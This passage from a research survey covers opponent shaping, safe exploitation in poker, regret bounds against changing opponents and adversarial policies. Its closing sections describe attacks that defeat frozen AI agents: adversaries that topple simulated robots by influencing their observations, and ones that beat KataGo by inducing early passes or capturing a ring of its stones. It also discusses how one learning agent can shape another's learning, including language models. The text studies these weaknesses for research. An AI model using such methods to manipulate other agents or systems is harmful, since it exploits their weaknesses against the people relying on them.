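Both gradients initially point the same way. The value peaks at 0.78 when the agent starts at 0.75. Above that, a higher start gives the agent a larger number after the update, but it also drives the opponent's number down faster. Meta-PG does not account for this second effect, so it keeps raising φ_i until it reaches 2, where the opponent's number is 0 and the agent earns nothing, which is less than it would have earned without training.

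Kim and colleagues ran this game with a step size of 0.75 and 200 random samples, and drew the opponent's starting point from between −1 and 1. Meta-PG got worse during meta-training, while Meta-MAPG converged smoothly to a winning policy.

The advantage depends on knowing something about the opponent's starting point. If the agent must choose one starting point for opponents that begin at 1 and −1 equally often, its average value is 0.5 − 0.5φ_i², which is highest at 0. Meta-PG's average gradient, −0.5φ_i, also leads to 0. The opponent's learning still depends on the agent, but no single starting point steers both opponents in a useful direction.

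### Tests against learning opponents

For the prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues drew opponents from a pool of policies. Some initially cooperated with probability above one half and others below, and the agent could not see which kind it faced. The opponents then all learned by policy gradient. Kim and colleagues measured the agent's total reward over the series of updates, with 64 episodes between updates.

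| Opponents | Meta-MAPG | Meta-PG |
|---|---|---|
| From the training distribution | 13.77 ± 0.25 | 6.13 ± 0.05 |
| From a different distribution | 11.12 ± 0.33 | 7.60 ± 0.07 |

Meta-MAPG's lead fell from 7.6 to 3.5 against unfamiliar opponents, but was still large compared with the variation between training runs. These opponents differed only in their initial policies and still learned by policy gradient, so the test does not show how well Meta-MAPG would do against an opponent that learns in another way or tries to influence how Meta-MAPG learns.

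Agents trained with Meta-PG defected from the start, and their opponents soon learned to do the same. Meta-MAPG's agent cooperated at first, which encouraged the opponent to cooperate, then exploited it by defecting. In rock-paper-scissors, Meta-MAPG's agent lost slightly in the first two rounds and won more in the next six. Agents trained with the other methods won at first, but by punishing the opponent's habit they taught it to play each move equally often. Influencing the opponent's learning was harder here than in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because the players' interests are completely opposed. Meta-MAPG also performed best in games with three and four players, though all methods earned less in these games because the opponents approached the equilibrium faster.

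Removing either of the two learning terms made Meta-MAPG clearly worse. Its reward also generally fell with fewer episodes between updates, because noisier learning steps are harder to predict and influence. This is a drawback in matches where opponents change after a few games.

In the cooperative cheetah task, Meta-MAPG performed about as well as Meta-PG. The two halves of the cheetah share a reward, so the partner's learning already tends to benefit the agent. Shaping can help most when an opponent pursuing its own interests would learn behavior that is worse for the agent, and when both would prefer some other outcome.

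### When both players try to shape

LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet. It did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game where LOLA makes both players worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Each rider wants to pedal forwards, but the combined force x + y should stay small. Their losses are

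L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

When the riders' forces, x and y, add up to 1, neither rider can gain by changing its force alone. If each force is 0.5, both losses are 0. A LOLA rider expects that if it pedals harder, the other will ease off. Both riders act on this expectation, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. At a step size of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9.

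A simple remedy, LookAhead, is to predict the opponent's step without trying to influence it. LookAhead stays at the right solution in the tandem game but mostly learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore proposed stable opponent shaping (SOS), which adds LOLA's shaping term, multiplied by a factor p between 0 and 1, to the LookAhead update. SOS lowers p when shaping would pull too strongly against LookAhead's direction, and when the players' ordinary gradients are close to zero, which suggests that they are near a solution. SOS brought the average loss to 0 in the tandem game and played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

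Letcher and colleagues also proved that SOS converges to a stable solution if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. The proof assumes that all players use SOS, so it does not apply when an opponent learns differently.

Shaping can also make learning more stable. In the two-number game, a pair of naive learners spirals away from the equilibrium at zero. With a step size of 0.5, their squared distance from it grows by 25% per update. If both players use the original LOLA rule with the same step sizes, this squared distance shrinks by about 19% per update, because the extra term pulls each number back towards zero. However, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that both LOLA and SOS diverge in this game at any step size above 1.

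Willi and colleagues wanted to remove LOLA's wrong assumption about the opponent. Assuming instead that the opponent uses LOLA, then that it uses LOLA and expects the agent to do so too, and so on, produces a sequence of updates that may not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1 and both riders at rest, the naive update is 2, LOLA's is 6, and the next two levels give 14 and 30.

COLA (consistent LOLA) avoids the endless sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player's update, until each update is the correct gradient step given the other. This requires no derivatives higher than the second. In the two-number game, any linear pair of consistent updates converges at any step size. In a simplified ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other may reject the offer. COLA was the only method tested that reliably found the fair split when each player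 assumed that the other takes large learning steps. With small assumed steps, every method led to the unfair split, and to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

COLA did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that even players with correct expectations of each other can move away from the stable solutions of the tandem game. This rules out the cause that earlier work had suspected, a wrong assumption about the opponent. Each player still has an incentive to push the other into a concession, even when it knows that the other is doing the same.

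### Shaping without access to the opponent's parameters

The basic forms of LOLA, SOS and COLA require the opponent's parameters and payoffs, which a real adversary is unlikely to provide. Foerster and colleagues replaced the true parameters with a model fitted to the opponent's observed actions. In the Coin Game, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour then fell from about 80% to 60%, compared with 50% for agents that ignore colour. Kim and colleagues found a similar loss when they used such a model in training, though Meta-MAPG still did better than Meta-PG. After meta-training, Meta-MAPG needs only the agent's own observations and rewards, so parameter access is a smaller problem if the training opponents are simulated.

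*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how later methods reduced these demands. POLA, or proximal LOLA, limits how far each update may change the agent's behaviour. One version works with a fitted model of the opponent's policy but still needs the opponent's payoffs and learning rule. LOQA instead influences the opponent through an estimate of how much the opponent values its actions, so it does not need to differentiate through the opponent's parameter update. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce LOQA's published results to their own standard and left it out of their comparison.

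Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, departs further from LOLA by treating the opponent's entire learning process as an environment for ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step of this larger problem, the agent chooses a policy for the next episode, both sides play, and the opponent learns from the result. Training maximises the total reward over many episodes, so the agent can discover by trial and error that a concession now leads the opponent to play in ways that bring the agent more reward later. Willi and colleagues note that M-FOS makes no assumption about how the opponent learns and needs only first derivatives.

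This answers the objection about naive opponents better than the one about access. The standard version of M-FOS observes both players' policies in matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and both players' rewards in the Coin Game. A later method, SHAPER, acts only on its own history. Lee and colleagues object that all these systems encode the learning procedure in a network that must be retrained for each game. Trial and error also requires opponents to practise against, and what works against them may not work against others.

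### Discovering an update rule

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, separates the learning rule from the policy it trains. After each match, a network with memory receives the agent's payoffs and a summary of the agent's experience: how often each situation occurred, what both players did in it, and what the agent earned. For each situation, the network outputs a change in the log-odds of the agent's two actions, and a second network, the policy, adjusts to match. The rule stays fixed during play while the policy keeps learning. DUOS never observes the opponent's parameters, policy or rewards.

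The outer loop trains the rule over "lifetimes" of 100 matches, each starting with a random policy. It adds random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforces the changes that led to higher returns later in the lifetime. As in evolution strategies, no gradient has to pass through either player's learning. The initial training pool was 40% copies of the agent, 40% naive learners, and 20% players that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. The researchers then repeatedly trained opponents to exploit the current rule and added them to the pool. In matching pennies, this reduced the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

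DUOS learned to exploit a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player initially cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. To check whether this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches using DUOS's final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation was a response to how DUOS's policy changed over time. This is stronger evidence of shaping than a high score, which a good fixed strategy might also achieve.

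Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But in training against copies, the program credited both players with the average of their returns, so a copy had nothing to gain by exploiting the other. Because this objective rewarded cooperation directly, the result does not show that DUOS learned to cooperate from self-interest alone, as LOLA did.

In the tournament table, a score of 1 is the best result among all entrants in that game, and 0 is the worst. Only four methods played all five games.

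| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS came first on average, but its lead over SHAPER depends on Chicken, a game in which both players do badly if neither gives way. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained to exploit naive learners and did not yield. DUOS did not yield to them either, so these matches mostly ended in crashes. Even the naive learner scored higher than DUOS in Chicken. Without that game, SHAPER would average 0.88 and DUOS 0.81.

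DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma for both Chicken and the stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt the stag but a lone hunter gets nothing. It placed third in Chicken, which is some evidence that a learned rule can transfer between games. The Coin Game has too many states to change the log-odds separately for each one, so Lee and colleagues used a variant of the rule that can only rescale an ordinary policy-gradient step. The variant learned to leave the step almost unchanged, and DUOS did not shape its opponent there. So far, the method has worked as intended only in games with two actions and a handful of situations.

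### Rules discovered without other agents

The approach in DUOS comes from single-agent research, where learned update rules are now competitive with hand-designed ones. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested such a rule in an agent whose partner was also learning. They used Disco103, a rule that earlier researchers discovered by training agents on video games and similar tasks. Disco103 has no term for the effect of the agent's behaviour on its partner's next update.

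Luo and Li compared two kinds of partner in a simulated flocking task where agents can shield each other from the wind. One learned from the games it played with the agent, while the other learned just as actively but from games in a separate copy of the environment. As the shielding was made stronger, Disco103's score stayed close to 0.3 with the first kind of partner but fell from −0.17 to −0.49 with the second. An agent can therefore benefit from its influence on a partner's learning without any mechanism for directing that influence, at least when the two share a goal. The result fits the cheetah experiment, where an explicit shaping term added little.

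Learning together also had drawbacks. In a navigation task, agents trained with partners that had learned elsewhere completed 56% of trials with unfamiliar partners, compared with 46% for agents whose training partners had learned from the games they played together. A team's score can hide this problem. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.07 during training, but when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original policy, the return was 0.12 lower than at the start. The agent had become worse on its own, and its partner had improved enough to make up for it.

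Luo and Li call their findings laws, a strong term for results from a few simulated cooperative tasks. Their method of swapping partners would still be useful in research on shaping because it can distinguish an agent that has learned to influence opponents in general from one that has settled into a routine with a particular opponent.

### Shaping between language models

A language model that adapts in context during play makes no parameter update for LOLA to differentiate through, so the shaper would have to learn by trial and error how its moves or messages affect the other model's later behavior. Model-free methods suit this because they need only the results of play.

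Learning to shape language models is likely to take a lot of compute. A version of DUOS trained only against copies of itself needed 256,000 lifetimes of training on the prisoner's dilemma, and a comparable version of M-FOS needed about 2.8 million. That many lifetimes take little compute when a policy consists of five probabilities, but a language model has to generate text for every move. A shaper could train against a smaller model, though its tactics might then depend on behaviour that larger models do not share.

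The experiments with MAGE did not involve shaping, because its opponents had fixed strategies and therefore no learning to influence. To test for shaping, one could let the opponent learn between games and then apply Lee and colleagues' check, replaying the match with the agent using its final policy from the start. If the opponent ends up behaving the same way, the agent has found a good strategy but has not shaped its opponent's learning.

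## What can be guaranteed against a changing opponent

An agent that adapts to its opponent, or tries to shape it, relies on the opponent behaving much like those it trained against. If the opponent behaves differently, adapting can be worse than not adapting, as it was for the agent whose opponent alternated rock and scissors. Safe exploitation methods, studied mostly in poker, limit how much an agent can lose by departing from equilibrium. Online learning methods limit how far the agent's total reward can fall short of a benchmark.

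### Profit and risk in rock-paper-scissors

An agent facing the opponent that plays rock half the time can play paper with probability p and otherwise choose equally among the three moves. It gains an average of 0.25p a round while the opponent keeps this habit, but loses an average of p a round if the opponent switches to scissors. If the opponent plays scissors in every round where it breaks the habit, the agent has a net gain only if the habit holds in more than 80% of rounds, whatever the value of p.

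The agent can earn twice as much for the same risk by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. When it mixes equally, it sometimes plays scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move.

| Agent's policy | Profit against the rock-heavy opponent | Largest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with p = 1/3, otherwise equal mixing | 0.083 | 0.333 |
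| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The policy without scissors earns two thirds of the possible profit, and earning the last third would triple the possible loss.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a general method for finding such policies. The agent has a model of its opponent but does not fully trust it. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most. The restricted Nash response is the policy σ that maximises

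w · u(σ, model) + (1 − w) · min u(σ, any opponent)

where u is the agent's average payoff. At w = 0 this gives an equilibrium policy, and at w = 1 a best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent mixes equally if w is below 2/3, plays paper and rock in the ratio 2 to 1 if w is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always plays paper if w is higher.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the policy that maximizes the weighted sum. A policy that did would have a higher weighted sum, which is impossible. They took the idea of limiting exploitability from *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), which calls a policy ε-safe if it never averages more than ε below a safe value.

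The test game was two-player limit Texas Hold'em. It has about 10¹⁸ states, so the researchers calculated policies for a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has 6.45 billion states. They typically built each opponent model from 5 million recorded hands. The table shows results for one weak program, A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

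| Policy | Against A60 | Average against the seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |

The restricted response gave up much of the profit against A60 but avoided the heavy losses against the others. Johanson and colleagues calculated similar responses to six more programs. Each of the seven responses did worse on average than the near-equilibrium program against opponents it was not designed for, so a wrong model still hurts performance. They chose w to keep exploitability near 100 in the simplified game, but exploitability in full Texas Hold'em may be different.

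The adaptive agent used a standard bandit algorithm to choose among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two competition programs for which it had no model. A version that chose among four ordinary best responses did poorly against them. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the approach to games with more players or partly shared interests, where each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response.

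A limit on exploitability applies to each game separately, so if the opponent discovers the agent's strategy, the agent can lose the permitted amount in every hand of a long match.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to protect the total instead. They had earlier conjectured that no agent can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, but the 2015 paper disproved this. The agent may risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it on average. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the budget that keeps track of this amount. In a game where the agent sees the opponent's moves, the budget starts at k₁ = 0 and changes by

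k_{t+1} = k_t + u(σ_t, b_t) − v

where σ_t is the agent's policy in round t, b_t the opponent's move, and v the value of the game. In each round, the agent may use only policies with an exploitability of at most k_t. The budget therefore never falls below zero, and the agent's expected total never falls below the value of the game times the number of rounds.

The budget is based on the average payoff of the agent's policy rather than its actual winnings, which may be due to luck. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors mixes equally in the first round, wins a point one time in three, and then risks that point by playing paper. An opponent that plays scissors takes the point back. If the agent doesn't win the first round, it has no winnings to risk and keeps mixing equally. Its expected total is 0 from the first round minus 1/3 from the second, which is below the game's value of 0.

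The budget can grow only if the opponent makes a particular kind of mistake, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. A strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium policy to which that strategy is not a best response. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium policy is to play each move with equal probability, and every move earns the opponent 0 on average against that, so every strategy is a best response. The budget therefore stays at zero, and to stay safe the agent must keep mixing equally forever, even if the opponent has favoured rock for a million rounds. All of Greenberg's profit in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark therefore required unsafe play.

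Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move that loses it 2 points whatever the agent does. This move is dominated, meaning each of the other moves is always better. If the opponent plays it once, perhaps by accident, the agent's budget rises to 2, and the agent can then play paper every time. If the opponent responds with scissors twice, the budget is back at 0 and the agent returns to equal mixing, with an expected total of 0. But if the opponent goes on favouring rock, the budget grows by an average of 0.25 a round, so a single mistake may let the agent exploit the opponent for a long time.

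In poker, the agent sees how the opponent played one hand, but not how it would have played other hands. The version that Jeary and Turrini describe works only if the agent sees the opponent's cards at the end of the hand. It then assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation the hand did not reach. This assumption keeps the guarantee valid, but may cause the agent to miss some gifts.

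### Weaker guarantees that allow more exploitation

McCracken and Bowling's earlier algorithm adds a small amount to the budget in each round, such as β/t in round t, whether or not the opponent makes a mistake. This allows some exploitation even in plain rock-paper-scissors. With β = 1, these additions total about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, which is the most the agent can lose on average. The loss per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, so the algorithm is safe in the limit. Jeary and Turrini regard the lack of a guarantee for finite matches as its main theoretical drawback. Still, 7.5 points is small compared with the 288 points per match that Greenberg won by exploiting its opponents' habits.

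*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead accepts a small probability of failure. The agent maintains a set of strategies that contains the opponent's strategy with high probability, and its expected payoff stays above the equilibrium level whenever the set does contain it. The paper applies the method to repeated rock-paper-scissors and to a robot that learned to return serves at table tennis. If an opponent suddenly changes strategy, the new one could fall outside a set built from past observations, so this type of guarantee is less suitable for opponents that switch.

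*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets a fixed floor on the agent's expected payoff. The agent starts from a policy with a known worst-case value, and every later policy must stay within an allowance ρ of that value, including policies played only to learn about the opponent. A wrong model of the opponent may reduce the agent's profit but cannot push its expected payoff below the floor. However, the allowance applies to each policy separately, so losses may again add up over a match.

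### Games too large to solve

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms require at least one exact equilibrium policy, but existing methods can only approximate an equilibrium in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game in the budget rule with the worst-case payoff of whatever policy the agent starts with. The agent plays this policy until its budget covers the risk of playing a best response to its model of the opponent.

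The change makes exploitation easier but weakens the guarantee. Suppose an agent starts rock-paper-scissors with a slightly flawed policy that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Its worst-case payoff is −0.1 a round, against an opponent that always plays paper. Whenever the opponent plays rock, the agent averages 0, so its budget grows by 0.1. The opponent has given nothing away in the original sense and has only failed to punish the agent's flaw. The agent can now risk that 0.1 anyway, but it is guaranteed only −0.1 a round.

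Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*. In a large game, even a policy that does not try to exploit anyone is usually exploitable, because no computer can calculate a perfect one. They therefore consider the traditional standard of safety too strict and propose "adaptation safety" instead.

A restricted Nash response is also slow to update, because it requires solving the whole game again whenever the opponent model changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* introduced Safe Exploitation Search, which recalculates only the rest of the game. The method has an upper bound on exploitability and a lower bound on performance. Ge and colleagues object that its strategies may not always be safe or more profitable.

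### Regret

Limits on exploitability hold against every opponent, including one that changes every round, but they don't guarantee any profit. If the opponent changes so often that the agent's model is always out of date, a safe agent may earn no more than the value of the game.

Online learning theory measures missed profit as regret, the difference between what a benchmark strategy would have earned and what the agent earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of games, the average shortfall per game approaches zero. How useful this guarantee is depends on the benchmark. If the opponent favours rock for 500 rounds and scissors for the next 500, a benchmark that can switch moves halfway can earn more than one that must play the same move throughout.

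| Type of regret | Benchmark | Total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-value regret | Value of the game | 0 |
| Empirical Nash-value regret | Value if the opponent could use only the policies it actually played | 83 |
| External regret | Best single policy in hindsight (always rock) | 125 |
| Dynamic regret | Best response in every round | 250 |

Dynamic regret is the measure closest to what an adaptive agent should aim for, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. If the opponent picks a new move at random each round, the benchmark, which uses the best response to each move, wins every round, while any real agent has an average payoff of 0. Guarantees for dynamic regret therefore depend on how often or how much the opponent changes.

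External regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent with one fixed policy. In the example, an agent that matches this benchmark still misses half of the possible profit. Low regret can also be misleading when the opponent reacts to the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret if we hold the opponent's recorded moves fixed, because defection was the better reply to each of them. But it eventually earns −2 a round, while cooperation would have earned −1. External regret doesn't account for the agent's influence on the opponent's future behaviour, which opponent shaping uses.

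### What is possible when the opponent's moves are hidden

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, published in February 2026, gives regret bounds that improve when the opponent changes less. A Markov game has several steps, and both players' actions determine the next state. The game is uninformed if the learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions, so it cannot directly work out how the two players' actions together lead to the next state.

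According to the paper, Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that external regret in this setting must be at least of order min(√(2^H · K), K), where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. With 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for roughly the first million episodes. They instead obtained a bound of order K^(2/3) for Nash-value regret. But this bound does not improve when the opponent never changes, and a learner can meet the Nash-value benchmark without exploiting such an opponent.

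The 2026 paper uses empirical Nash-value regret instead. Its benchmark is at least as high as the value of the game, and if the opponent never changes, it equals the best response to the opponent's policy. The bound is of order

min( √K + (C·K)^(1/3), √(L·K) )

where L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. C adds up, over all episodes and steps, the distance between the opponent's current policy and one fixed mixture of the policies it used. In the example with 500 rounds of each habit, L is 2 and C is 125. The table shows the bound for a million episodes, without constants, logarithms or factors for the size of the game.

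| Opponent | L | C | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Switches once, to a very different policy | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 |
| Changes slightly in every episode | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes greatly in every episode | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

The algorithm does not need to know C or L in advance. In each state, it runs a bandit method that can handle arbitrarily changing rewards, and restarts this method at increasingly long intervals. Fast-growing intervals make learning efficient against a steady opponent, while slower growth limits the damage from a varying one. The algorithm also keeps an optimistic estimate of what the agent could earn. If actual rewards fall further below this estimate than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, the opponent has probably switched, and the whole algorithm starts again. After enough of these full restarts,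 it uses slower-growing intervals.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and policies that stay fixed within an episode. The main theorem also assumes that the opponent's policies do not depend on the learner's past actions, although an appendix has a similar result for opponents that react. Nobody knows whether the worst-case rate of K^(2/3) can be improved, since the known lower bound is only of order √K. An algorithm that tried every deterministic policy would achieve √K, but the number of such policies is exponential in the number of states.

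The omitted factors matter in practice. For a fixed opponent, the full bound is of order √(H⁵ · S · A · K), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For a small game with 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, this is about 7 million after a million episodes, even without the logarithms. An agent could lose at most 10 million, because each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The theory therefore describes how regret grows in the long run, but gives almost no information about a short match.

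### When every player meta-learns

The results so far concern one agent and an arbitrary opponent. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, published in October, consider a group in which all agents meta-learn together. Each agent i has a starting policy θ_i, and all of them adapt when they face a new game m. The expected return of agent i after adaptation is

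Ψ_i(θ) = average over m of J_{i,m}(U_m(θ))

where θ contains all the starting policies, U_m is the adaptation rule, and J_{i,m} is the agent's return in game m. A meta-Nash equilibrium is a set of starting policies from which no agent can raise its own Ψ_i by changing its starting policy alone. If there is only one game and nobody adapts, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Gradient methods look for stationary points, where no small change gives any agent a first-order improvement. Yan and colleagues prove that these points are exactly the meta-Nash equilibria if each agent's set of possible policies is bounded, closed and convex, Ψ_i is smooth, and gradient domination holds. Gradient domination means that wherever a large change would help an agent, the gradient already points to an improvement. The function θ³ between −1 and 1 violates this because its slope is zero at θ = 0, although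 θ = 1 gives a higher value. Earlier research established a similar property for ordinary Markov games, but Yan and colleagues assume that gradient domination holds after adaptation. The theorem also doesn't establish that training reaches a stationary point.

In a Markov potential game, one common function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. If each agent adapts independently of the others' policies, the starting policies that maximise this function after adaptation, on average over the games, are a meta-Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no such function, because the players can keep improving in an endless cycle, each switching to the move that beats the other's. The result therefore applies better to cars merging on a motorway, which Yan and colleagues used to test their method, than to wrestlers.

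Neither result covers the neural-network version. Its parameters are unbounded, and there is no proof that its returns satisfy gradient domination. Each agent adapts by a gradient step that depends on the other agents' policies, so adaptation is not independent. Training also leaves out the second derivatives, so it does not follow the exact gradient of the objective. The motorway tests showed faster adaptation than ordinary pretraining, but the theory does not guarantee that the networks reach a meta-Nash equilibrium. Even if they did, that equilibrium would not protect an agent from an unfamiliar opponent that adapts by a different rule.

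### Guarantees for trained adapters

Meta-PG and Meta-MAPG have exact formulas for their training gradients, but no proven limit on how much an adapted policy can lose. The convergence proof for SOS covers only games in which all players use it, and the theory for TAO and OMIS covers only how they recognise opponents and improve their replies. None of these results bounds the agent's losses against an arbitrary opponent or its regret against one that keeps changing.

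Adapting to an opponent can make an agent easier to exploit. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* attributes this to the agent's policy overfitting to its current opponent, and proposes a training method to counter it.

In a small game, a designer could add a guarantee by applying the budget rule to any proposed policy, whether it comes from a poker solver or a trained network, as long as the designer can calculate its exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) does this for restricted responses by computing each candidate's exact worst-case loss before the agent uses it.

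No comparable calculation exists for simulated wrestlers. Researchers can train an opponent to beat a given policy, but this gives only a lower bound on the policy's worst loss. Regret bounds don't help either, because a match in the 2017 experiments lasted only 300 episodes. For now, the case for trained adapters in such games depends on their results against the opponents researchers have tried.

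## Policies trained to beat one fixed opponent

When researchers can't calculate how exploitable a policy is, they can train an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the policy it attacks is called the victim. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found adversarial policies that beat simulated robots trained by self-play. Later researchers found adversarial policies against the strongest publicly available Go program.

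### Freezing the victim

The attacker controls one player in a two-player game. The victim controls the other, and its parameters never change. If π_v(b|s) is the probability that the victim takes action b in state s, then the adversary's action a leads to the next state s′ with probability

P(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b|s) · P(s′|s, a, b)

A frozen victim is part of a stationary environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker needs to play many games against the victim but doesn't need its parameters. Gleave and colleagues consider this setup realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

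### Robots that fall over

The victims were policies released by Bansal and colleagues, each trained through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train each victim. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

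In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time. An adversary trained to beat one fixed runner won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversarial goalkeeper in a penalty shootout never stood up either.

In sumo, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule, which helped the adversary. They counted a fall before any contact as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

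The attack worked poorly on four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of its inputs. An ant's joint positions make up 15 of the other player's inputs, while a humanoid's make up 24. Ants are also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs. Both factors suggest that the RoboSumo wrestlers in the meta-learning experiments would be less vulnerable, since they have at least four legs and cannot observe their opponent's limbs.

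To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Runner | Ordinary blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | at most 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but was almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

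The researchers also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, the intermediate values a network computes before its output. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. Those from games against the adversary were the least probable. An opponent that moved at random produced activations that were almost as improbable, but it won less than 1% of the running and sumo games. An unfamiliar opponent is therefore not enough to defeat these victims. Through training, the adversary had found particular unfamiliar postures that led them to take bad actions.

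### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, which also learned by self-play. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, then a search explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits.

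Like KataGo, the adversary used search to choose its moves, but it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The attacker therefore needed to run the network but not to read its parameters. An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo without search, then used later versions and deeper search as the adversary improved.

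The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game, and won under the scoring rules that KataGo was configured to use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues prohibited such early passes, this adversary lost every game.

They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. Training this cyclic adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The table shows this adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo.

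| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

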